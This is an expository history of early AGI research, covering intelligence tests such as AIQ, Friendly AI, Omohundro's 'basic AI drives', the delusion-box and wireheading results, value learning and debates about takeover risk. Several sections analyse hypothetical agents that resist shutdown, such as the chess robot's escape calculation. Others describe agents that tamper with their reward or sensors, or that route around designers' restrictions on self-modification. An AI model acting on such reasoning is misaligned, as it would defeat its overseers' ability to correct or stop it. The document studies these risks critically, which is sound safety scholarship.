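Nobody can compute K for every environment, so the formula cannot be used directly as a test. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, predicted that simpler measures of complexity would lead to practical tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating complexity by generating random programs, one symbol at a time, and using each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already gives them more weight. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

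The programs were written in an extended version of BF, a language with eight instructions that read and write symbols on a tape. On each turn, the agent wrote one of five symbols, and the program returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn, or that never read input or wrote output. They ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acted at random would score zero.

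They tested six agents on episodes of up to 100,000 steps, usually with 10,000 sampled programs. The agents' best scores followed the expected order, with MC-AIXI first, only in the longest episodes. In shorter ones, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn.

Ondřej Vadinský, a researcher in Prague, later reran the test with new programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) reproduced the ranking under the default settings. The table lists the agents from lowest to highest score after 100,000 steps and shows how far his best results differed from the originals.

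| Agent | How it chooses actions | Difference in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | Not reported |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | Learns a value for each action in each situation | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, and also gives credit to earlier actions | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, and adjusts its own learning rate | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
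| MC-AIXI | Learns a model from suffix trees and plans by sampling | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

MC-AIXI's larger difference may come from its settings, since the original settings were not known. Vadinský tried 840 combinations. After 100,000 steps, agents that planned only one step ahead averaged about 40 points, compared with about 49 for agents that planned two to five steps ahead. Among the agents that planned further ahead, reducing random exploration over time raised the average from about 42 to 51. So a good part of MC-AIXI's score depended on its exploration heuristic.

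Legg and Veness had reported that the results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols. Vadinský found that the ranking changed and that MC-AIXI's performance dropped most with more symbols, perhaps because he had tuned the agents for five symbols. In the published study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), he called the test seemingly reliable but sensitive to its settings, and perhaps not complex enough. In *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he still judged it the most suitable practical method available.

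The 2011 result modestly supports starting from an ideal, because the agent derived from AIXI beat simpler learners once it had enough experience. But none of the six agents was an assembled system like Novamente or LIDA. There was also reason to doubt that such tests measure general intelligence. In a related experiment that Legg and Veness discuss, people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning, the method behind three of the agents in the table. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

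### Preschools, ladders and IQ tests

Builders of assembled systems preferred tests that resembled human or animal life. Goertzel adapted the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development, and in 2009 he and a colleague proposed a virtual preschool where AI systems would build with blocks, play and talk with teachers. Evaluators would look for steady progress across many activities. In another popular test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

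Wang and Goertzel describe other ideas in their 2012 collection. Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck wanted to climb a "ladder of intelligence" by matching the abilities of simpler animals before attempting those of humans, and they compared the skills of octopuses with those of people. Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato proposed giving machines the intelligence tests that psychologists use on humans. Critics questioned whether passing such tests is necessary or sufficient for machine intelligence.

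These tests cover abilities that people recognise as useful, but designers can prepare for them by building in knowledge of blocks and kitchens. An evaluator may then mistake the designers' understanding for the machine's. A random BF program is much harder to prepare for, but it may be unrelated to any problem that matters.

The two approaches were closer in theory than in practice. Legg and Veness noted that a test could use a programming language in which realistic environments had short descriptions, so that its score reflected the challenges of the real world. They chose a very simple language partly because a realistic one would be far harder to develop. Goertzel, working from the other approach, proposed an alternative measure in 2010. As Vadinský explains, it weights environments and goals by their relevance to the agent instead of their simplicity, and a second version adjusts the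 score for the computing resources the agent uses. A virtual preschool could be one sample from such a measure.

### Why nobody ran a shared test

No published study appears to have given the same general test to an agent derived from the ideal and a large assembled system. One obstacle was computing time, since testing an agent on 10,000 programs for 100,000 steps each requires a billion decisions. A system that took a tenth of a second per decision would need more than three years on one processor. Legg and Veness did not run the full 10,000 samples even for MC-AIXI. The systems were also suited to different inputs, as Novamente's methods for language and three-dimensional objects would have been useless on a tape of five symbols, and MC-AIXI could not have handled the images and speech of a preschool.

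Games were a possible compromise. Schmidhuber and two colleagues suggested in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that the universal measure could work with a narrower class of environments. But the two sides would still have had to agree on which games to use and how much built-in knowledge the agents could use. Goertzel also defined intelligence differently, as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gave complex environments almost no weight.

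The assembled systems were also unfinished, and their designers expected the main benefits to appear only when all the parts worked together. A low score would therefore have given them little reason to change their designs. Their expectation may have been reasonable, but it made the theory of cognitive synergy hard to test before someone had built a complete system. Supporters of the ideal could similarly blame a poor result on MC-AIXI's short memory or small computer without giving up AIXI.

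The wider field had not solved the problem a decade later. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) still called for a way to define and evaluate intelligence that would let researchers compare two systems with each other and with people.

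## What safety problems did the ideal agent bring to light?

The tests that AGI researchers proposed measured how well a system pursued a goal, but not whether anyone would want a very capable system to pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute took up that question around 2000, while planning an AGI of his own. Over the next decade, he and several others turned from particular designs to ideal agents such as AIXI, because a theorist can work out what an ideal agent would do without building one.

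### A design that would rewrite itself

Yudkowsky called his design deliberative general intelligence and described it in a chapter of the 2007 AGI book. Pennachin and Goertzel grouped it with designs that begin from a "maverick cognitive science theory", and noted that it did not combine existing AI algorithms. The design divides a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A concept is a pattern the system learned from its senses and can impose on a mental image. For example, the thought "triangular light bulb" applies the concept "triangular" to the image produced by "light bulb". Deliberation strings such thoughts together to solve problems.

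Yudkowsky intended the system, which was never built, to understand its own code and improve it repeatedly. Its goals would therefore have to survive many rewrites by a machine that might become much more intelligent than its programmers. In September 2000 he paused work on the design to write a short paper about this problem. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced the draft eight months later, when it was more than twice as long as the rest of the design document.

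*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly AI" for systems that can make plans in the real world and that benefit people without harming them. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a safeguard would eventually fail. He also advised designers to assume that they could not restrain the AI by force.

His ideal was an AI that would do the right thing even if every programmer had described it wrongly. He imagined a country where one party wants cars to drive on the left and another wants them on the right, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and choose it, whatever either party preferred. To make this possible, he proposed that the AI treat its stated goals as uncertain and the programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones.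 If a programmer typed a goal incorrectly, the AI could recognise the error by considering what had caused the programmer to type it.

Goertzel called the document the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But it contained no theory precise enough to prove or test that an AI would interpret its programmers this way.

### The turn to expected utility

Yudkowsky soon changed his mind about most of it. In 2008 blog posts, he described coming to see Bayesian probability and expected utility as the standard for any mind, a change he placed mainly in 2002 and 2003. Expected utility separates what an agent believes from what it values. An agent could learn everything about human morality and give it no weight, because learning changes its probabilities but not its utility function.

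This made Yudkowsky's earlier plan look dangerous. He had hoped that a sufficiently intelligent AI would repair mistakes in its goals, but an expected-utility maximiser will do so only if its existing goals give it a reason to. He therefore began to look for an exact way to specify goals and keep them stable, which led him towards decision theory and the view that a safe design needs a proof.

In June 2006 he told Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, that he could not think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except possibly a section that rederived a standard Bayesian result. He still accepted some of the document's criticisms of other methods. His remarks appear in *Re* (Hibbard, 2006), an email in which the two argue about Hibbard's plan for safe AI.

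### Smiles without happiness

Hibbard wanted to make machines safe by shaping their values, because he thought rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were hopelessly ambiguous. In 2001 he proposed training a machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then fix this ability in place and use it to reward a superintelligent machine whenever people were happy.

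In a draft paper, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the solar system with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He compared this with a possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network trained to detect tanks. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because all the photographs with tanks showed cloudy weather.

Hibbard replied that the scenario was inconsistent because it assumed a machine clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell a person from a smiley face. He also said that reinforcement learning was a type of problem many algorithms could solve, so the failure of a primitive neural network proved nothing about it. He had already revised his plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, earning reward when people agreed with its judgments. A second layer would reward behaviour that led to happiness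 as the machine then understood it.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell a smile from a smiley face, but might not classify them as people wished. In his example, the training data contain three human smiles, marked as good, and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The machine is later given 18 new items, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all 15 training examples, but they classify the smileys differently. More intelligence would not settle which rule is right, because the answer is not in the new data. He thought the revised plan had the same fault, since the machine might build tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

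Hibbard pointed out that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in similar ways, and that almost everyone agrees a smiley is not a human being. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn this too. He also asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version of the plan. This version averaged happiness across people, so the machine would have no simple motive to change their number. It also counted anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so the machine would have no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed these details as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

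Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant. But a machine that knows people do not count smileys as happiness could still collect reward for making them if the part that issues the reward counts them. His best answer was to keep correcting that part, which works only while people can still do so and the machine does not control what they appear to say. Yudkowsky's example shows only that a machine *can* learn the wrong rule, since adding smileys to the bad examples would eliminate that particular mistake. Hibbard did not claim certainty, because he thought nobody could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever and "more likely" was about the best anyone could offer.

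### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about a machine with a badly chosen goal. At a workshop after the first AGI conference, in March 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that even a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous. His example in "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

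The robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even without an instinct for survival. Suppose it values each game it wins equally and wins five a day. Its owner plans to switch it off tomorrow, but it could otherwise run for another 1,000 days. If an escape attempt would take all of today and have a 10 percent chance of success, the robot would give up five wins for an expected gain of 500. It should try to escape unless something else in its utility function makes the attempt undesirable.

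The same argument applies to resources, since more computing power, energy or material would help with almost any goal. Omohundro also expected the robot to protect its utility function. If someone changed its goal from winning at chess to winning at draughts, it would then play little chess, which would be a bad outcome by the standard of its original goal.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript that Omohundro revised and approved, includes three exceptions to this last drive:

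- An agent might have a strange utility function that rewards it for changing that function.
- The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it does not expect to need.
- An agent might deliberately add a desire for revenge and reveal it, so that others believe its threats and leave it alone.

He thought the first two unlikely and the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting.

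He also doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. If a designer blocked the robot's access to its own code, or gave it a strong aversion to changing that code, the robot would look for a way around the restriction, such as building a second machine to do the forbidden calculations. This assumes that the robot's main goal still favours self-improvement.

### From limited systems to utility maximisers

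Omohundro claimed that his argument applied to almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference. Most of the conference systems, such as Novamente and LIDA, did not maximise an explicit utility function, so he had to show that self-improvement would lead them to maximise one.

Omohundro relied on a version of the Dutch book argument that covers preferences as well as beliefs. In his example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay $1 for each move they prefer, three moves cost them $3 and bring them back to where they started. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competitors and natural selection remove only the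 weaknesses they happen to exploit, but Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for every weakness in itself and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, a later critical study by Bales, separates the claim that an agent can be exploited unless it maximises expected utility from the claim that a sufficiently sophisticated system is unlikely to be exploitable. Both claims have gaps. The theorem describes consistent choices but does not predict how a particular program will change over time. A system may also face no trader able to exploit it, or may refuse to repeat a trade that has already cost it money.

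In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Omohundro had given strong evidence that an ordinary AI design *could* develop these drives, but that he needed further assumptions to claim it very likely *would*. A real system can only approximate the ideal agent. People are not expected-utility maximisers either, yet they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick.

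They added that becoming a utility maximiser has its own risks. A maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in something the function includes. A system that did not fully understand its own values might therefore refuse to write them down as a function, because the function could leave something out. A group of agents might also agree to stay less than fully rational to cooperate.

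Their other objection was that any sequence of choices maximises *some* utility function, if the function can be complicated enough. For example, a machine that switches itself off on request maximises a function that assigns high value to switching off on request. Omohundro's predictions therefore need an extra assumption about the function, such as that it is simple and covers events far into the future. They considered this assumption plausible, since most goals that people propose for AI are much simpler than human morality.

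They suggested treating the theory like the supply and demand curves of economics, as a simplified model that is useful even when real cases differ from it. A designer who thinks a system will not resist shutdown would then have to identify which of Omohundro's assumptions the system violates. This use of the argument is reasonable, but much weaker than a forecast about almost every powerful AI.

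### The delusion box

Omohundro's chess robot keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can change the number without playing chess. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its reward channel in this way.

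In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the problem more precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by adding a "delusion box" to an ideal agent's environment. On each turn, the agent acts on the world and writes a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box changes it as the program directs, and the agent sees only the result. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

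They compared four agents that plan in the same general way as AIXI but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The rewards it receives | Yes | The box can display the highest reward on every turn |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Yes | The box can display success sooner than the agent could achieve it |
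| Prediction-seeker | The number of correct predictions | Yes | The box can produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | How many hypotheses its experience rules out | Not consistently | Faked observations reveal nothing more about the world |

The agents do not know about the box in advance, so each must become confident enough that it exists before using it. The reinforcement learner will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1 / (2 − r) to the box's existence, if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box and the maximum reward is 1. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 67 percent. The goal-seeker may need far less confidence, because its utility function halves the value of success with each turn of delay. If the box can fake success in two turns and real success takes ten, a probability just above 1 in 256 is enough.

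The prediction-seeker tries to avoid surprises, so it replaces its observations of the complicated world with a predictable signal. The knowledge-seeker has nearly the opposite goal of finding observations that contradict as many of its hypotheses as possible. Once it knows the box exists, it can learn little from a signal it wrote itself, so it goes back to studying the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only threat is that the environment might replace the agent's code with a program that can no longer produce reward. As long as this never happens, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward forever, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that seeks only to preserve its own code. It can fake the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, which lets it still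 detect threats. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder choice, because faking their observations prevents them from detecting threats.

This supports Omohundro's claim about self-protection, but only for an agent that knows its own code is at risk. Ring and Orseau also assumed an agent with unlimited computing power, and they called their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all the arguments were proofs. Some arguments cover only versions of the agents that already know their environment completely, though Ring and Orseau expected versions that had to learn about it to behave similarly.

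They concluded that the knowledge-seeker might be the best design for an AGI, since it was the only agent that behaved as its designers intended. But this does not make it safe, because an agent that values only information has no reason to avoid harming people who get in the way of an informative experiment.

Omohundro's remedy for wireheading was to define utility by what happens in the world. In Hibbard's 2012 version, the agent learns a model of its environment and calculates utility from the model instead of directly from its observations. If it considers using the delusion box, its model predicts that the display will change while the world stays the same, so it gains nothing. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he compared this with a person who refuses wireheading because they currently care about their health and relationships. He admitted that the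 agent needs an accurate model, but replied that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a later paper from the Singularity Institute, excludes reinforcement learners from its analysis, partly because they might wirehead. It considers machines whose utility functions assign values to states of the world. Such a machine has no reason to use the box. But somebody still has to write its utility function, and the dispute over smiles had shown how difficult that is.

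### Learning what to value

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed that designers need not write a complete utility function in advance. His agent starts with many possible functions and a rule for deciding how probable each one is, given everything it has seen and done. It then chooses the action with the highest value by this formula:

value of an action = Σ(futures) P(future given action) × Σ(U) P(U given future) × U(future)

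For each possible future, the inner sum averages the value of that future over every utility function U, weighting each U by the probability the agent would assign to it if that future happened. The outer sum weights these averages by how likely each future is.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post, gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to a person who is either at work or at home. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the person is at work, a delivery to the right place earns 10 points, and asking first loses 1 point but always gets a true answer. Flying straight to work earns 6 points on average and asking first earns 9, so the drone asks.

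The formula makes Yudkowsky's 2001 idea more exact by treating what people say as evidence about the goal. In an online newsgroup discussion of Dewey's paper, Curt Welch complained that Dewey had described a reinforcement learner without mentioning the field (Tyler and Welch, 2011). Value learners and reinforcement learners are similar, but a reinforcement learner tries to increase the signal it gets from people, while a value learner uses that signal to work out what it should increase.

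A value learner can still cheat if its rule for updating is badly designed. Suppose the "at work" function gives a work delivery only 7 points because the route is long, while the "at home" function gives a home delivery 10. A drone that honestly finds out where the person is scores 8.2 points on average. If the rule accepts any reading from the location sensor, the drone can set the sensor to "home", become certain that the "at home" function is correct, and score 10 by delivering a sandwich to a house that may be empty.

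Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that interfere with how they learn their values. He reported a complete solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions. Roughly, the agent must never expect its own actions to shift those probabilities in a particular direction. The drone may look for the person, because it cannot predict what it will find, but it gains nothing by altering the sensor. Armstrong acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build a general agent that met these conditions.

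According to the abstract Tyler quoted, Dewey concluded that the conditions on a value learner are in some ways less demanding than those on other designs. The designer does not have to know the right utility function, but must include an acceptable one in the initial pool and specify what counts as evidence for it.

### Why a proof cannot vouch for its successor

AIXI's definition places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can damage or change it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei acts on his world from outside, like a person playing a video game, and AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can think about and change herself. While solving a problem, she may also create other optimising systems that may work against her goals.

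Omohundro expected an agent like Emmy to make sure that any new version of itself kept its goals. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to work out how an agent could be certain of this. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, defines "tiling" agents as ones that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most obvious way of building such an agent does not work.

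Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, since it would then have to do all the successor's thinking itself. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
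2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove step 2 *within* T. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though step 2 looks obvious to anyone who trusts T. The theorem states that, for any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. If T could prove step 2 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

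Löb's proof uses a sentence C that means "if T proves C, then S", which can be constructed with Gödel's methods. The assumption of trust is that T can prove "if T proves S, then S". Reasoning within T, assume that T proves C. Then T also proves that it proves C, so by the meaning of C it proves S. By the assumption of trust, S is true. This shows, within T, that if T proves C, then S is true. That is what C means, so T has proved C and therefore also proves S.

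A stronger system can be used to justify trust in a weaker one, so the agent could give its successor a system that lacks one of its own assumptions. But the successor must then give up another assumption to build the next machine, so an agent that starts with 100 such assumptions could approve a chain of at most 100 successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this, but did not regard the underlying problem as solved. A Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty if it has to justify a new proof searcher by relying on what that searcher will prove.

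The obstacle applies to agents that demand a proof before they act. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be very confident in its successor without proving step 2. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would approve a successor like itself. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of a decision theory in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its evidence.

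## Could a system built from heuristics be made safe?

By 2010 the Singularity Institute wanted something close to a proof of safety before anyone built an AGI, and Ben Goertzel was building OpenCog without one. Over the next three years Goertzel, Pei Wang and several others argued with the institute's staff about whether a machine assembled from many imperfect methods could be safe enough to build. They argued mostly in blog posts, comment threads and published dialogues.

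### The "Scary Idea"

When Goertzel blogged about his AGI project in 2010, commenters told him they hoped it would fail, because creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody. He replied that October in his essay on the IEET website, giving the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Eliezer Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this belief, so he reconstructed one from four premises. Two of them concern a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people can react.

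| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence may tend to bring empathy with it |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would soon lose all respect for them | Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably robust |
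| Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and progress to that point should be fairly gradual |
| A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist | Nobody knows the probability, which depends on features that researchers will discover by experimenting with early systems |

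Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if its premises are true. His answer to the second premise is the weakest. Human values have changed among people with the same kind of brain and body, but that does not show that a machine's version of those values would change no more than ours have.

His doubts are also consistent with a large risk. If the chance of a hard takeoff is 30 percent and the chance that it ends in disaster is 50 percent, the overall risk is 15 percent, which is well short of "highly likely" but far higher than engineers accept for a bridge. Goertzel gave no such numbers, but he agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He thought the benefits justified going ahead, since an AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

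### GOLEM and the artificial toddlers

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. Besides his objections about physical assumptions and imprecise goals, he expected any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources to be somewhat unpredictable. He also thought that people understand human values mostly through experience and empathy. A machine would therefore learn them best by interacting with people, which is hard to formalise or guarantee.

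He had nevertheless sketched a candidate for a provably safe system called GOLEM, a design for a superintelligent machine that could rewrite itself extensively and might still keep its original goals. He considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published, but like AIXItl, it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel cited his work on GOLEM as one reason to expect practical systems to be unpredictable. But one design that needs a lot of computation does not show that every safe design must. A system can be unpredictable in detail and still stay within strict limits. For example, the programmer of a strong chess program can make sure that all its moves are legal without being able to predict them.

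His alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would use the results to develop a theory of AGI, and humanity would then decide whether, for example, to build a superhuman AI, pause development, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. This plan depends on his answer to the third premise, because the experiments are safe only if an artificial toddler cannot start a hard takeoff.

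### What the institute conceded

In early 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's new executive director, discussed these questions with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They began by disagreeing about probability. Muehlhauser said that a machine meant to model reality as accurately as possible should approximate Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory. Goertzel replied that no theorem identifies the best way to reason with very limited computing power. He used probability in OpenCog but treated it as one useful tool among several.

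Goertzel then described an exchange with Anna Salamon, a member of the institute who gave a guest lecture in his class at Rutgers University in 2010. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a roughly human-like system goals that looked friendly, then raise it with care. She then made the weaker claim that the risk was not zero and said that people should be very careful.

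Goertzel's answer refutes the argument from random minds, but the second premise of the Scary Idea is about the very kind of deliberately human-like mind he described. Falling back on "not zero" also ignores the range of probabilities that matters most. Risks of one in a billion and 15 percent are both above zero, but only the second would be a strong reason to stop.

Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the argument and write up whatever he still believed. He and Salamon had recently written a paper arguing that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value. Goertzel mostly agreed with that paper, but pointed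 out that it did not defend the Scary Idea, which is a stronger claim.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine might devote itself to turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would keep its goal, for the reasons Steve Omohundro gave in his paper on AI drives. Goertzel suspected that real systems would drift away from goals like that because explicit goals could never fully control them, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument. He added that Omohundro's drives would appear only among separate AIs competing for resources. This objection doesn't answer all of Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot had a reason to avoid being switched off even without competitors.

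### Wang's case for education

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Muehlhauser wanted the world to speed up safety research and slow down work on making AI more capable. Wang objected that most of the conclusions from Muehlhauser's institute were about systems like AIXI, which did not fit Wang's definition of intelligence, and did not apply to a system like NARS.

In the kind of adaptive system Wang had in mind, designers can choose the initial goals, but the system derives new ones from its beliefs, which come from experience. A derived goal may not follow logically from the original goal, may conflict with it, and can come to influence the system's decisions more than the original does. For example, a household robot whose initial goal is to please its owner might learn that a tidy house pleases her. If it then pursues tidiness for its own sake, it may throw away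 papers she wants to keep.

Wang concluded that safety would come mainly from education, which meant controlling the system's experiences, especially early ones. He compared designing a safe AI in advance to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. Researchers would learn how to educate such systems by working with "baby AGIs". He did not think education could guarantee safety, since a system with good goals can still do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. Designers might get a guarantee by fixing all the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but the system would no longer be intelligent.

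Muehlhauser replied by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to other goals. He agreed that experience would change the instrumental goals, but he expected the agent to protect its final goals, as Omohundro's chess robot would. He also pointed to research that could be done without a working AGI, such as finding out what people want.

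His argument applies to a system that keeps its final goals separate and can foresee how they might change. In the system Wang described, final goals do not stay separate, so the argument does not show that NARS would protect its first goals. But if experience can keep changing a system's goals, later experience can also undo its education. Wang's account therefore makes unsafe behaviour harder to rule out, which gives builders more reason for caution.

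Some readers of the dialogue made a similar point. One noted that children routinely grow up to be awful people, and that Wang's view was no argument against slowing down capabilities research. Another replied that most children grow up to be average, and a third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. A fourth thought teachers would have much more control over an AGI's development than parents have over a child's. This control is an advantage, but teachers who had it would not necessarily know which lessons would last.

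### Who would get there first

By January 2013, Joshua Fox and Sotala had offered a criticism more sympathetic to the Singularity Institute in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They described the plan as developing a perfect theory of safe AI, then using it to build a working AGI before anyone else built one. The institute led in the theory because almost nobody else worked on it. But Fox and Sotala argued that a team willing to use imperfect heuristics would have a decisive advantage in building an AGI, so the first one would probably resemble OpenCog. Such systems would need safeguards, even imperfect ones.

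Fox and Sotala thought the institute's theory was unlikely to save much time in building an AGI, although some people there had told them it would also provide a better way to build one. Researchers had turned AIXI into only a few toy systems, and any practical version of the institute's ideal would need compromises too. A proof about the ideal would not cover these compromises, and the proof itself might be wrong. A cryptography researcher commented that he had seen a theorem from a major journal turn out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

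Fox and Sotala compared a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety with a 40 percent chance of achieving a method that is 40 percent safe. Multiplying the numbers gives a 10 percent chance of a safe outcome for the first strategy and 16 percent for the second. They thought researchers could pursue both. They also accepted that the institute's strategy might be right, even if it was unlikely to succeed, if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but they did not think anyone knew that it was.

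Yudkowsky replied that the comparison depended on a number nobody could justify. He had heard many ideas whose inventors thought they had a 40 percent chance of working, but he believed they had none. If he was right, the second strategy's chance was zero, not 16 percent. His main reason was that a self-improving system would have to survive a very large number of changes to itself.

### A billion modifications

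Suppose each time a system modifies itself there is a small chance, p, that the change corrupts its goals. The chance that one modification goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)^n if they are independent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications but gave no value for p, the chance that any one of them causes a failure. If p is one in a billion, a billion modifications would cause one failure on average. Some systems would have two or more failures and others none, so the chance that a system fails at least once is 63 percent. This chance changes quickly with p.

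| Chance of failure per modification | After a million modifications | After a billion modifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.001% | 1% |

Yudkowsky wrote that over a billion modifications, any independent chance of failure would add up to about 1. The table shows that this holds for failure rates well above one in a billion but not for much lower ones. But it would be very hard to show by testing that the rate is low enough. To be 95 percent confident that it is below one in a billion, testers would need to see about 3 billion modifications without a failure, under the same conditions the system will face later.

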